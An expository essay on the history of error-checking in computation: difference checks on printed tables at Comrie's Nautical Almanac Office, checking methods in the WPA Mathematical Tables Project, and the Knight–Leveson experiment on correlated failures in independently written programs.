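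Changing the method would not have exposed the errors in the French solar and lunar tables if both computers took their figures from those tables. To catch them, the second computer needed a different source, but tables with different titles could share one. A computer who checked a logarithm in Gardiner's tables against Sherwin's could have been comparing two copies of Vlacq's figure.

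## Difference checks at the Nautical Almanac Office under Comrie

One person can test a table without a second computer, or any other table, if its correct entries change smoothly. Suppose a printer sets the cubes of the numbers from 0 to 8 and puts 65 in place of 64:

| Number | Cube as printed | First difference | Second difference | Third difference | Departure from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
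| 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 7 | +1 |
| 2 | 8 | 19 | 19 | 3 | −3 |
| 3 | 27 | 38 | 22 | 9 | +3 |
| 4 | 65 | 60 | 31 | 5 | −1 |
| 5 | 125 | 91 | 36 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 216 | 127 | 42 | | |
| 7 | 343 | 169 | | | |
| 8 | 512 | | | | |

The third differences of the cubes should all be 6. Each one combines four neighbouring entries. The 7, for example, is 65 − 3×27 + 3×8 − 1. The faulty entry appears in four successive differences, in a different position each time, so its error of +1 is multiplied by 1, −3, 3 and −1 in turn.

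This pattern shows which entry is wrong and by how much. The first wrong difference is the 7, which is computed from four entries. The correct 6 above it is computed from three of the same entries but not 65, so 65 must be the wrong entry. The 7 is 1 too large, so 65 is also 1 too large.

In general, an error of e in a single entry changes p + 1 of the pth differences, by

(−1)ʳ × p! ÷ (r!(p − r)!) × e, for r = 0, 1, …, p

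The multipliers are the binomial coefficients with alternating signs, such as 1, −4, 6, −4, 1 for fourth differences. The largest is 6 for fourth differences and 70 for eighth differences, so a small error in the table becomes a large one in the higher differences.

For most useful functions, no column of differences is exactly constant. J. C. P. Miller (1950), in *Checking by Differences*, advises subtracting until the signs of the differences become irregular. By then the function's own differences are smaller than the effects of rounding, and the checker can treat them as zero. Miller's example is a table of five-figure logarithms in which log 19 has two digits swapped, 1.27857 for 1.27875. Four of the fifth differences near it should be 0, 2, 1 and −4, in units of the last decimal. With the misprint they are −180, 182, −89 and 14. Ignoring signs, the first three are close to 10, 10 and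 5 times the error, so Miller adds them to get 451 and divides by 25 to get an error of about 18. Adding 18 to the last digits of the misprint restores the correct logarithm.

### Comrie's machines

L. J. Comrie, an astronomer from New Zealand, joined the Nautical Almanac Office in 1926 and was its superintendent from 1930 to 1936. Columbia University Computing History's *L.J. Comrie* quotes a description, perhaps partly joking, of the people who computed the Almanac before Comrie as "retired Cornish clergymen with long white beards", working from dog-eared tables of logarithms. According to *Handling Figures*, a 1936 report in the New Zealand newspaper The Post, the office did nearly all its computing by hand until 1926, with seven-figure logarithms as a main tool. Clerks also did the differencing by hand, which was slow, and they had to take great care not to make new errors in the subtractions.

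For years Comrie looked for a commercial accounting machine that could do the work of Babbage's unfinished difference engine, and in 1933 he found one, the National, which had six registers for holding numbers. To difference a column, a machine must hold the previous entry and its differences, subtract each from its successor, and print the results. The National could do this up to the fifth differences. Comrie described it that year in "Modern Babbage Machines".

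Donald Sadler, who joined the staff in 1930 and succeeded Comrie, writes in *A Personal History of H.M. Nautical Almanac Office* (2008) that the introduction of the National "transformed the methods of checking and calculation". Permission to buy one was hard to get, so Comrie persuaded the British Association for the Advancement of Science to buy one and keep it in his office, where it was also used for the Association's tables. The government later paid for a second machine that could add in degrees, minutes and seconds. *Scientific Computing in Great Britain* (1946) reports that British research establishments were using fifteen Nationals by 1946, several times as many as were in similar use in the United States, where the machine came from.

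An operator could check several hundred values an hour. The machine printed two copies of the values, and the staff pasted one of them onto the sheets that went to the printer. Nobody had to copy out the figures after checking them, a step that used to introduce errors. If the operator keyed a value wrongly, the machine printed the wrong value along with the jump it caused in the differences.

The Post reported that by 1936 the office was neither duplicating nor repeating its calculations. It called repetition "the poorest possible check", because whoever repeats a calculation is liable to repeat the mistake. The newspaper admired Comrie and credited his methods with "absolute accuracy", but Sadler's memoir shows that the office sometimes paid for a second computation.

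Differencing also exposed pairs of slips that cancelled out before the end of a run of additions. Sadler had to guard against these in his first job for the Almanac, filling in the moon's hourly positions between values twelve hours apart. Differencing the finished hourly column would show both slips, because the first differences jump at each one.

Most of the cost figures are for computing rather than checking. Comrie had the moon's position worked out to the year 2000 on Hollerith machines, which add numbers punched as holes in cards. He put the cost at under £1,500, against at least £6,000 by hand. For some routine work, including differencing by hand, the office paid one penny per hundred figures. Wherever differencing could replace a second computation, Comrie also saved the whole cost of that computation, which had been a large part of Maskelyne's spending.

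He also used the National to check other people's tables. He found several thousand errors in a Japanese set by Hayashi, mainly of Bessel functions (which describe, among other things, the vibrations of a drum). The German table maker Brandenburg offered money for every error in his seven-figure tables, and Comrie collected on quite a number.

### How small an error shows

A misprint of 18 units in the last decimal is easy to see, but an error of one or two units may not be, because rounding has already moved every entry by up to half a unit. At worst, the rounding errors alternate between +½ and −½, and each subtraction doubles them. They can reach 8 units in the fourth differences and 128 in the eighth, or 2ᵖ⁻¹ in the pth, so only a larger difference proves that someone has made a mistake.

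Miller uses this to work out how large an error can go undetected. If an entry is wrong by e units, the error contributes 6e to the fourth differences, and rounding in the neighbouring entries can reduce this by up to 5. The result is certain to prove a mistake only if 6e − 5 is more than 8, so an error of 13/6, or about 2.17 units, can just escape detection. For differences of order 2k, the limit is 4ᵏ divided by the largest binomial coefficient, minus ½.

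| Order of difference | Largest multiplier of an error | Most that rounding alone can produce | Comrie's working limit | Largest error that can escape, in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2.17 |
| 6th | 20 | 32 | 22 | 2.70 |
| 8th | 70 | 128 | 80 | 3.16 |
| 10th | 252 | 512 | 300 | 3.56 |

Higher differences magnify an error more, but they also magnify the rounding, and the last column gets slightly worse. Further subtraction therefore helps little once the function's own differences have become negligible.

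Rounding errors almost never combine to produce the worst case, so Comrie used lower limits, based on his examination of many tables. Rounding alone exceeds these limits about once in a hundred differences. With his limit of 80 for eighth differences, the largest error that can escape detection falls from 3.16 units to about 2.5, but someone has to investigate the false alarms. The people who made the table can do this easily because they have the extra decimals from their working, whereas anyone checking a printed table may have to recompute the entries. Miller also suggests differencing the values before rounding them, with at least one extra figure, so that any mistake big enough to need correcting stands out.

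Many errors in printed tables are smaller than these limits. Vlacq's six wrong values, once shortened to seven decimals, were off by one unit in the last figure, as were the 450 wrong values in the last 8,000 of Babbage's logarithms. Comrie tolerated errors of one or possibly two units in the last figure of the positions of the sun, moon and planets, which is about the accuracy that fourth differences can guarantee.

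### What the check misses

A table can pass a difference check and still be wrong. If someone computes n³ + n instead of n³, the column runs 0, 2, 10, 30, 68, 130, and its third differences are still all 6. Adding 5 to every cube also leaves the third differences unchanged. Taking pth differences removes any error that follows a polynomial of degree less than p, and very nearly removes any other error that changes gradually down the column. A wrong formula or constant usually produces such errors.

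The Almanac Office had a recurring source of errors that difference checks could miss. In 1925 astronomers moved the start of their day from noon to midnight, but the tables the staff computed from still counted from noon. Despite elaborate warnings, people sometimes applied the twelve-hour correction with the wrong sign. If they did so for a whole column, every position would be a day out, but the differences would show nothing wrong.

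The check is also weak near the ends of a table. If the printer sets the last cube as 513 instead of 512, only one third difference changes, from 6 to 7, and the error could be in any of the four entries used to compute it. In a rounded table, the last entry has a multiplier of 1 in the fourth differences instead of 6, so by Miller's reasoning an error of up to 15.5 units there can go undetected. Computing a few extra entries beyond each end solves the problem.

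Some tables, such as star catalogues, are not smooth. A star's position cannot be predicted from those of its neighbours in the list, so differencing could not have caught the error in χ Cephei.

Tables of the factors of whole numbers have the same problem, so Comrie had to rely on repeated reading. Sadler recalls that Comrie tried to find out how many errors there were in one such table, by Gifford. The first reading found about 300, an independent second reading found another 20, and a third found 5 more. If all the errors had been equally easy to spot, the first two counts would imply that each reading caught about 93% of the remaining errors, leaving only one or two for the third. Sadler gives only rough numbers, but they suggest that the surviving errors were harder to see than the rest, and that different readers tended to miss the same ones.

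### The error in the Opus Palatinum

The error that faded over 86 pages of the *Opus Palatinum* seems like one that differencing would miss, but that depends on how the error arose.

The cosecant of an angle is 1 divided by its sine, and the cotangent is the cosine divided by the sine. For very small angles the sine is close to zero, so a tiny error in it causes a large error in both. Roegel (2011), in *A reconstruction of the tables of Pitiscus' Thesaurus mathematicus*, explains that Rheticus, who computed most of the work, had not taken the sines to enough digits. The first line of the table, for ten seconds of arc, shows how few he used. The correct cosecant is 20626.48063. The sine is 0.00004848137 to eleven decimals and 0.0000484814 to ten. Dividing 1 by the ten-decimal sine gives 20626.46706, which matches one of the two wrong values on that line.

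The error shrank as the angle grew because the same amount of rounding in the sine changes the cosecant less at larger angles. It shrank unevenly because some sines round up and others round down. If Rheticus also used ten decimals for the next few sines, the first five cosecants were wrong by about −0.0136, +0.0038, +0.0002, −0.0008 and +0.0006.

Differencing would not have helped with those five. The cosecant falls by half between the first entry and the second, and its differences do not shrink. Miller warns that differences may grow if the steps between entries are too large. By the sixtieth entry, at ten minutes of arc, the eighth differences of the correct cosecants are below 500 units of the tenth decimal. Those of cosecants computed from ten-figure sines would typically be in the millions. Anyone who had taken eighth differences would have seen the errors within the first few of the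 86 pages.

Hutton's *Trigonometrical Tables, &c* describes the *Opus Palatinum* as printing the differences of all its numbers, so its makers had already done the first subtraction. But at ten minutes the first differences are around 5.6, and the errors in them would have been a few millionths. These errors only become obvious after several more subtractions.

Adriaan van Roomen, the mathematician who noticed the flaw, used a different property of the correct values. His formula is equivalent to the rule that the cosecant and cotangent of an angle add up to the cotangent of half the angle. If the makers also rounded the sine of twenty seconds to ten decimals, the cosecant and cotangent entries for twenty seconds add up to 20626.488. The cotangent of ten seconds should equal that sum, but the table has 20626.467. This test works on the first lines of the table, where differencing fails.

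A smoother error would have passed both tests. If every sine had been too large by one part in a million, all the cosecants and cotangents would have been too small in the same proportion, so the columns would still have been smooth and van Roomen's sums would still have been equal.

### What a second computer still adds

Differencing checks results against a known property of the right answer, as do tests of whether a language model's answers are logically consistent with one another. It therefore works just as well when several people make the same mistake. If three of Prony's computers returned the same wrong number in an otherwise correct column, the differences would still jump.

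A second human computer is most useful for catching the smooth errors that differencing cannot detect, provided that this person works out the formula and constants afresh. The Almanac Office needed such a check on the positions of the moon it was computing from the astronomer E. W. Brown's tables. Brown's instructions were complicated, and different members of staff had calculated the many contributions to each position at different times. Comrie therefore agreed to a series of completely independent checks and asked Andrew Crommelin, a retired astronomer from the Royal Observatory, to compute the moon's position at intervals of 100 days. Computing the position for a single date took an experienced person about six hours.

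Very few of Crommelin's positions agreed with the office's. Sadler, who had to reconcile the two sets, found that Crommelin had misread some of Brown's instructions, made systematic errors in using the tables, and made frequent arithmetic mistakes. The few agreements were accidental. After many sessions at Crommelin's house, Sadler concluded that the office's figures followed Brown's tables, apart from some very minor queries.

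Crommelin and the office had both started from Brown's tables, so the exercise could not show whether the tables were right. Brown tested the tables by comparing the moon's predicted positions with the times when observers saw it pass in front of stars.

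## Layers of checking in the Mathematical Tables Project

Comrie ran the Almanac Office with a small trained staff and good machines. The Mathematical Tables Project, which started in New York in January 1938, had hundreds of workers with little schooling. It belonged to the Works Progress Administration (WPA), which created public jobs during the Depression. Desk calculators were fairly common by then, but according to the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, the project did most of its calculations with pencil and paper because it had to employ as many people as possible.

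According to NIST, the US standards institute, the Mathematical Tables Project had a staff of 450 by 1940 and was the largest computing organisation in the world. Grier (1998), in *The Math Tables Project of the Work Projects Administration*, contrasts it with earlier groups, most of which used well-educated assistants who could work on their own.

Scientists did not expect much of the Mathematical Tables Project. The WPA struggled to find a mathematician to lead it, because WPA projects had acquired what Grier, in *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, calls "the taint of failure". Rankin, in *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project*, repeats one critic's argument that scientists are successful, the poor are not, and therefore the poor should not do computation.

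The job went to Arnold Lowan, a Romanian immigrant who taught mathematics and physics in New York. He recruited Gertrude Blanch from his evening class on relativity and put her in charge of the mathematics. She had a doctorate from Cornell but no academic post. Before that, she had done clerical work for fourteen years, rising to office manager for a hat maker.

### Red numbers and black numbers

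Most of the computers had no training in negative numbers. Blanch had them write positive numbers in black and negative numbers in red, and hung large signs with the rules for addition. The sum of two black numbers was black, the sum of two red numbers was red, and a black and a red number went to the subtraction team. She moved people with more training on to subtraction and multiplication. Prony had divided the work among his computers in much the same way.

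Blanch's worksheets broke each problem into very small steps and let the human computers check their own work and one another's. Floor supervisors then reviewed the sheets, followed by Blanch. The NSA's account also describes a separate group that looked for errors after the first group had finished. It is unclear how often these reviewers recomputed a figure and how often they only looked it over.

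Far fewer people worked on the plans. Blanch's main colleague was Ida Rhodes, a mathematician who had also worked as a nurse. Rhodes recalled spending much of each day looking after human computers who had tuberculosis, epilepsy or other long-term conditions, so she and Blanch started their own work in the evening, after everyone else had gone home.

### The exponential table

One of the project's first books, published in 1939, gives about 53,000 values of eˣ, the number e (about 2.71828) raised to the power x. In *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's tables of the exponential function*, Roegel (2017) draws on the original book's introduction to describe how the staff made it.

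They began with 72 key values, for powers such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.01 and −0.01, and computed each one directly from the series

eˣ = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …

An earlier table maker, C. E. Van Orstrand, had already published these values, but the staff worked them out again.

Next they filled in the intermediate values by multiplication. Multiplying e^0.02 by e^0.01 gives e^0.03, and multiplying the result by e^−0.01 should return e^0.02. Suppose a computer working to five decimals swaps two digits and writes e^0.03 as 1.03054 instead of 1.03045. Multiplying back gives 1.02029, which does not match the 1.02020 on the line above.

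This return step takes as much work as doing the first multiplication twice, but it is a better check. The digits are different, so someone who tends to drop a carry in a particular place will probably not face the same carry again. Disagreements are also easier to settle. Maskelyne's comparer had to find out which of two people was wrong, whereas a mismatch here narrowed the error to one or two multiplications that somebody could redo.

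After every ten steps the chain reached a value that the staff had already computed from the series. If nobody had noticed the swapped digits, the chain would have given 1.10526 for e^0.1, whereas the series gives 1.10517. This comparison also catches an error that multiplying back would miss. If e^0.01 were wrong and someone had computed e^−0.01 as its reciprocal, multiplying back would still return the previous value at every step, but the chain would not match the next key value.

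The staff carried the main chains to 25 decimals, although the book prints at most 18. The seven spare digits made it very unlikely that a value would round the wrong way, as the logarithm of 22,397 does when it is calculated to too few decimals.

They then applied what they called the curvature test. For neighbouring entries a distance h apart,

eˣ⁺ʰ + eˣ⁻ʰ − 2eˣ = h²eˣ + h⁴eˣ/12 + a very small remainder

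With x = 0.5 and h = 0.1, the left side is 0.01650096 and the first two terms on the right add up to 0.01650095. In the finest part of the table, h was 0.0001, and for powers up to 1 the remainder was too small to affect the twenty-fifth decimal. The staff centred the test on every second entry, so each of those entries was tested once and each entry between them twice.

The left side is a second difference, but the test is stricter than an ordinary difference check because the formula predicts the difference's value. If every entry had been too large by 1 in the sixteenth decimal, the higher differences would have shown no error, but the curvature test would have been off by ten units in the twenty-fifth decimal. A table in which every entry was too large by the same factor would still have passed the curvature test, and only the values from the series protected against that error.

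### The final manuscript

The tests so far applied to the working figures, and somebody still had to copy those out for the printer. The staff therefore tested the final manuscript too. They added its entries in groups of ten and compared each total with one computed in advance. Because each entry is the previous one multiplied by e^0.0001, the total should be the first entry times 10.0045014…

The staff also took fourth differences in groups of five entries, with the last entry of each group also the first of the next. The differences and the totals of groups of ten each catch some errors that the other misses. Swapping two entries in a group of ten leaves the total unchanged but makes the differences jump. The differences are less sensitive at the entries where two groups meet, as they are at the ends of a table. If the staff differenced the printed eighteen decimals, this test could have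 missed an error of up to 15 units there, but any single error of ten units or more would show in the total.

(The limit that Roegel quotes for the fourth-difference test is a few hundredths of a unit in the eighteenth decimal, much less than rounding alone can produce. Either the staff differenced unrounded values or they made some allowance for rounding.)

For at least some volumes, the printer photographed the manuscript instead of setting it in type. Archibald (1943), in *Recent Mathematical Tables*, describes this process for the 1940 book of sines and cosines, whose manuscript the staff had tested by differencing it twice. Photographing the manuscript avoided typesetting errors, such as an upside-down 9, and the need to check typeset proofs against the manuscript. But photographic printing can still spoil figures. In a table of probabilities that another publisher produced by a similar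 process in 1942, Archibald found blackened numbers and numbers with parts missing, and in some places he could not be sure which digits the author had intended.

### Logarithms from a table of 1778

For its four volumes of natural logarithms (1941), the project did not start from scratch. Roegel (2017), in *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)*, explains that it used the 48-decimal logarithms of Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery lieutenant, first published in 1778. Wolfram's table covered every number up to 2,200 and the primes up to 10,009. The staff found the logarithms of other composite numbers by addition, and those of larger primes from the formula

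ln n = ½[ln(n − 1) + ln(n + 1)] + 1/(2n² − 1) + …

The first prime whose logarithm they needed was 10,037. Its neighbours are 10,036 = 2² × 13 × 193 and 10,038 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 239, so they could compute its logarithm from six of Wolfram's logarithms and one small fraction.

Starting from an old table was risky. Wolfram's table had the wrong logarithm for 829, which, if uncorrected, would have spoiled the entries for all 120 multiples of 829 below 100,000. Twelve other logarithms were also wrong. Most or all of the thirteen errors were misprints.

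The staff computed the table to 20 decimals and differenced it, then rounded it to 16 and differenced it again. Multiples of 829 lie far apart, so a wrong one would have stood out in a smooth column.

Volumes 3 and 4 give the logarithms of the same numbers divided by 10,000. The staff added corresponding entries in groups of ten and checked that the totals differed by 40 ln 10, or about 92.1034. Then they checked against a table made elsewhere, A. J. Thompson's twenty-decimal common logarithms, by adding his values in groups of ten and multiplying the totals by ln 10 to convert them to natural logarithms. This check covered the numbers from 10,000 to 100,000 except those between 20,000 and 30,000, whose logarithms Thompson had not yet published. They found no error in either table.

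### Volumes and errors

NIST credits the project with 37 volumes, while Grier credits it with 28. They were probably counting different things, since the project also issued many short papers. A 1945 price list from the National Bureau of Standards, the project's sponsor, lists pamphlets of a few pages at 25 cents and bound books of 500 pages at $2. The exponential table cost less than half a cent a page, whereas Archibald complained that a calculating-machine company's trigonometric table cost about nine cents a page. The low price doesn't show what the computing cost, because the WPA had hired the human computers to relieve unemployment.

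According to the NSA's account, users found "few, if any" errors in the tables, which is slightly too generous. The first volume of *Mathematical Tables and other Aids to Computation*, a journal the National Research Council published from 1943, carried almost seventy numbered notices of errors in tables, ten of them about the project's tables. No other table maker had as many, although the journal reviewed more tables from the project than from anyone else. A notice may list one error or a hundred, so the count is not an error rate. The National Bureau of Standards later reissued the project's second volume of probability functions (1942) "with corrections".

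When people tested individual tables, the results were very good. Almost eighty years after the exponential table was published, Roegel examined a number of its values and found no errors. Archibald thought that the checks on the sines and cosines supported the makers' belief that the table was "free from error". Comrie, who was keen on finding other people's errors, asked Lowan for two more pages so that the sines would run just past 8π. Rhodes recalled that Albert Einstein told Lowan the project was doing a marvellous job.

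### Repetition and planning

Expertise alone did not produce accurate tables at the time. Robert Benson, a practising engineer, published seven-figure trigonometric tables in 1927. He calculated many values himself but grew tired of the work and copied most of the tangents from Brandenburg, who had taken them from Rheticus's sixteenth-century tables. The copied tangents contained about 150 errors of one unit in the last figure. Benson learned of the errors from another table maker but left them in the third edition because he thought they made no difference to an engineer.

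A WPA project in Philadelphia did better with a worse source. In 1941 it prepared an eight-figure table of sines for the US Coast and Geodetic Survey, largely from a book by Emma Gifford in which the Survey listed nearly 1,280 errors. The Philadelphia workers differenced the values and added them across and down. Comrie then compared a ninth of the entries with a better table, and the only errors he found were of one unit in the last figure. These are only two cases, but in both the kind of checking seems to have mattered more than who did the arithmetic.

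In New York, the computers' checks on one another could catch a slip in addition but not a mistake in a worksheet. Nobody seems to have drawn up a second, independent set of plans. The mathematical tests partly made up for this because they used different formulas from those used to compute the values. If Blanch had put a wrong coefficient in the series, the result of the chain of multiplications would not have matched the next key value. If she had put a wrong coefficient in the curvature test, correct entries would have failed it and somebody would have investigated.

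These accounts don't include the computers' error rates, so it is hard to tell how much the peer checking contributed. Careful workers could have produced a very accurate book, but so could careless ones whose mistakes the tests caught. The WPA's purpose probably helped in either case, because Lowan and Blanch had to find work for people and checking provided some. For the Board of Longitude, by contrast, a second computation was a large expense.

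Comparison with tables made elsewhere could check the project's plans as well as its arithmetic, but such tables did not always exist. Thompson's logarithms covered most of the project's logarithm table. For the sines and cosines, Archibald notes that earlier tables contained all the values up to 1.6, but only those at intervals of 0.1 between 1.6 and 25, which is one entry in a hundred.

Checking the project's tables of heat radiation by a second method could not reveal errors in the two physical constants that both methods used. The tables give the energy that a hot body emits at each wavelength. Bateman (1943), in *Recent Mathematical Tables*, reports that the staff computed values from series and checked them by numerical integration, which adds up the area under the curve. For one of the constants, the project used 1.436 on the advice of the Bureau of Standards, while another table of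 the period used 1.432. The modern value is about 1.4388, so the two methods could agree to all five printed figures and still be wrong in the third or fourth. Lowan's staff knew that the constants might change, and the introduction explains how to correct the tables for new ones.

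## The Knight–Leveson experiment on independently written programs

Running a program twice on the same input can expose a faulty machine but not a faulty program, because the program makes the same mistake both times. To check software by duplicate computation, someone has to write the program again. Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and L. Chen proposed this in papers published in 1977 and 1978 and called it N-version programming. Several teams, N in total, write programs from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Every version runs on every input, and a voting program outputs the majority answer.

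Suppose that three versions each fail on one input in a thousand. If they fail independently, two or more fail together on about 3 × 0.001² of inputs, or three in a million, so the vote is more than 300 times as reliable as a single version. Advocates of the method based several proposals on this arithmetic. Avizienis suggested that versions might not need the usual testing. Others wanted to run two versions on huge numbers of test cases and count every matching answer as correct. Someone proposed buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

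Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) mentions these proposals along with systems already in use. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs gave different results. Both systems responded safely when their programs disagreed, but neither was protected if both programs made the same error.

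### Twenty-seven programs for one task

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, doubted that people who work separately make unrelated mistakes. Earlier experiments could not settle the question, and in two of them the researchers had assumed that an answer was correct if both versions of the program gave it.

Knight and Leveson had students in senior and graduate classes, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, each write the same program. The task came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 points on a plane, representing radar echoes, and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. It tests fifteen conditions, such as whether a group of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results by rules given in the input. Each student's program had to report its intermediate results as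 well as its decision, for a total of 241 true-or-false values.

The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project, although they could consult any books. They emailed questions about the specification, and if a question revealed a general flaw, everyone received the answer. There were few such questions, because another group had already used an earlier version of the specification and found its ambiguities.

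Each student got fifteen worked examples for debugging. The finished program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every version. Rare faults can get past 200 tests. The worst version later failed on about 1% of inputs, and a program with that failure rate has about a one in seven chance of passing.

Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran all the versions on one million random inputs. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 values differed from those of a "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. Because this method compared separately written programs, it could not reveal a mistake that the gold program and all 27 versions shared. A mistake in the gold program alone would have made all 27 versions appear to fail on the same input,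 but no more than eight ever did.

### Failures on the same inputs

Twenty-three of the 27 programs failed on fewer than one input in a thousand, including six that never failed. Most of the 27 were more reliable than their programmers had guessed.

If the versions had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, a figure that follows from their separate failure counts. In fact this happened on 1,255 inputs:

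| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The excess is largest in the lower rows of the table. If the versions failed independently, we would expect three or more to fail together on less than one of the million inputs, but they did so on 704.

For their statistical test, Knight and Leveson worked out the probability P that two or more independent versions fail on a given input. It is 1 minus the chance that none fails and minus the chance that exactly one does. With n inputs, the number of joint failures K should be close to nP, and

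z = (K − nP) ÷ √(nP(1 − P))

measures the gap in standard deviations. A value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. They got 100.51.

One might suspect that students at the same university had learned the same bad habits. But when Knight and Leveson first went through the shared faults, they found that every one involved versions from both places. Their table of joint failures between the two universities includes these pairs (the expected numbers are the products of the separate failure rates, times a million):

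| Virginia version (failures) | Irvine version (failures) | Joint failures if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 8 (323) | No. 20 (936) | 0.3 | 323 |
| No. 7 (71) | No. 14 (1,368) | 0.1 | 71 |
| No. 3 (2,297) | No. 22 (9,656) | 22 | 52 |
| No. 6 (1,149) | No. 22 (9,656) | 11 | 15 |

Version 20 failed on every input where version 8 failed, although their programmers lived on opposite sides of the country. The correlation between the two versions' failures was 0.59. The failures of versions 6 and 22, by contrast, were fairly close to independent. How much protection a second version gave therefore depended heavily on which version it was, and passing the acceptance tests did not indicate how much protection it would give.

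### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half involved more than one program. The faults that appeared in only one program were often clerical errors. In one program, an i written in place of a j caused 1,297 failures.

The shared faults were subtler. Several parts of the specification require the program to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can test this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. The omission caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and all 37 were among the 231.

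Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this gives the same result, but the cosine hardly changes near zero. To six decimals, an angle of 0.0005 radians has the same cosine as an angle of zero. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made two or more versions fail together on only eight inputs.

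Versions could also fail together without having the same fault. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced some of the joint failures to mistakes with no apparent connection, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs. The same inputs triggered these mistakes, because certain special cases caused trouble at several points in the solution. Looking only for identical mistakes in the code would therefore have missed part of the correlation.

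Knight and Leveson offered two explanations for why so many of the surviving faults were shared. Some parts of the problem may be harder, so that different people make mistakes in the same place. Or people may also make many unrelated mistakes, but compilers and tests catch most of those and leave the common ones. Comrie's repeated readings of Gifford's table of factors seem to have had a similar effect. Experience did not prevent shared faults. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other programs.

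### The dispute with the method's advocates

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment in print for several years. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson quote the objections at length and call one "truly outrageous".

Much of the criticism concerned the quality of the programs. Avizienis wrote of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had data to support this. Their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an experiment that Kelly had run at UCLA, although they conceded that Kelly might have deliberately chosen hard inputs. More testing might not have helped either. In a study of eight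 versions, Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused correlated failures, perhaps because people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

The critics also said that their own results differed. At UCLA, pairs of programmers had written a flight-control program in six languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that this was a count of identical faults. The UCLA group had not reported how often its versions failed on the same input, so it had not tested independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less room to differ. The Virginia and Irvine students worked from six pages that stated what the program should do but not how.

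Joseph's more interesting objection was to the definition of failure. If two of three versions are wrong in different ways, they do not outvote the correct one, and the system can at least report that it has no majority. Since a single wrong value out of 241 counted as a failure, some of the 1,255 coincidences might have been harmless disagreements of this kind. Knight and Leveson replied that a system without an answer has also failed. This is reasonable for a missile defence but less so for the Gothenburg signals, which could turn red when there was no answer. Their stronger reply was that a student at Virginia had repeated the voting separately for each of the 241 values, and the results did not change.

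A larger experiment supported Knight and Leveson. Twenty teams at four universities had written programs for NASA, by a method close to the one used at UCLA, and Kelly was among the researchers. The programs failed on 0.6% of inputs on average, and their failures were again not independent. This makes it hard to blame the 1986 result on careless management. Students wrote the programs in all these experiments, however, so the results may not carry over to professionals. (Knight and Leveson thought that professionals might even make more similar mistakes than students do.)

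Knight and Leveson claimed less than their critics supposed. They had rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently, but only for one small program, and they advised against relying on the method in critical systems if the safety calculation assumed independence. American regulators wanted critical systems in airliners to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

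Airbus used separately written programs in the A320, A330 and A340 but did not rely on them for certification. Boeing decided against them for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have meant restricting communication between its software and systems engineers, which it relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements. Years later, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described the correlation of faults as "a debatable topic".

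### Why separate programmers fail together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee at NASA had already shown that programs were unlikely to fail independently even if their programmers never communicated. Their model treats writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that people might write for a given specification. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written version fails on input x. Then θ is near 0 for an easy input and 0.5 for one that half of all programmers get wrong.

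For any given input, two separately written versions do fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But the versions have to work on many inputs, so one must take the average of θ² over all of them. The variance of θ is, by definition, the average of its square minus the square of its average. Therefore

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. (Strictly, inputs that never occur in use may differ.)

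Suppose that θ is 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.005², or 0.0025%, of inputs. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.25%, a hundred times as much. This happens even if the programmers worked separately, because a version fails only on the hard inputs, where the other has a 50% chance of failing too.

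A vote of three versions fails when at least two of them do, which for a given θ has probability 3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³. The next table spreads the same average failure rate of 0.5% over the inputs in four ways:

| θ on the hard inputs | Share of inputs that are hard | Two versions both fail | A vote of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100% | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
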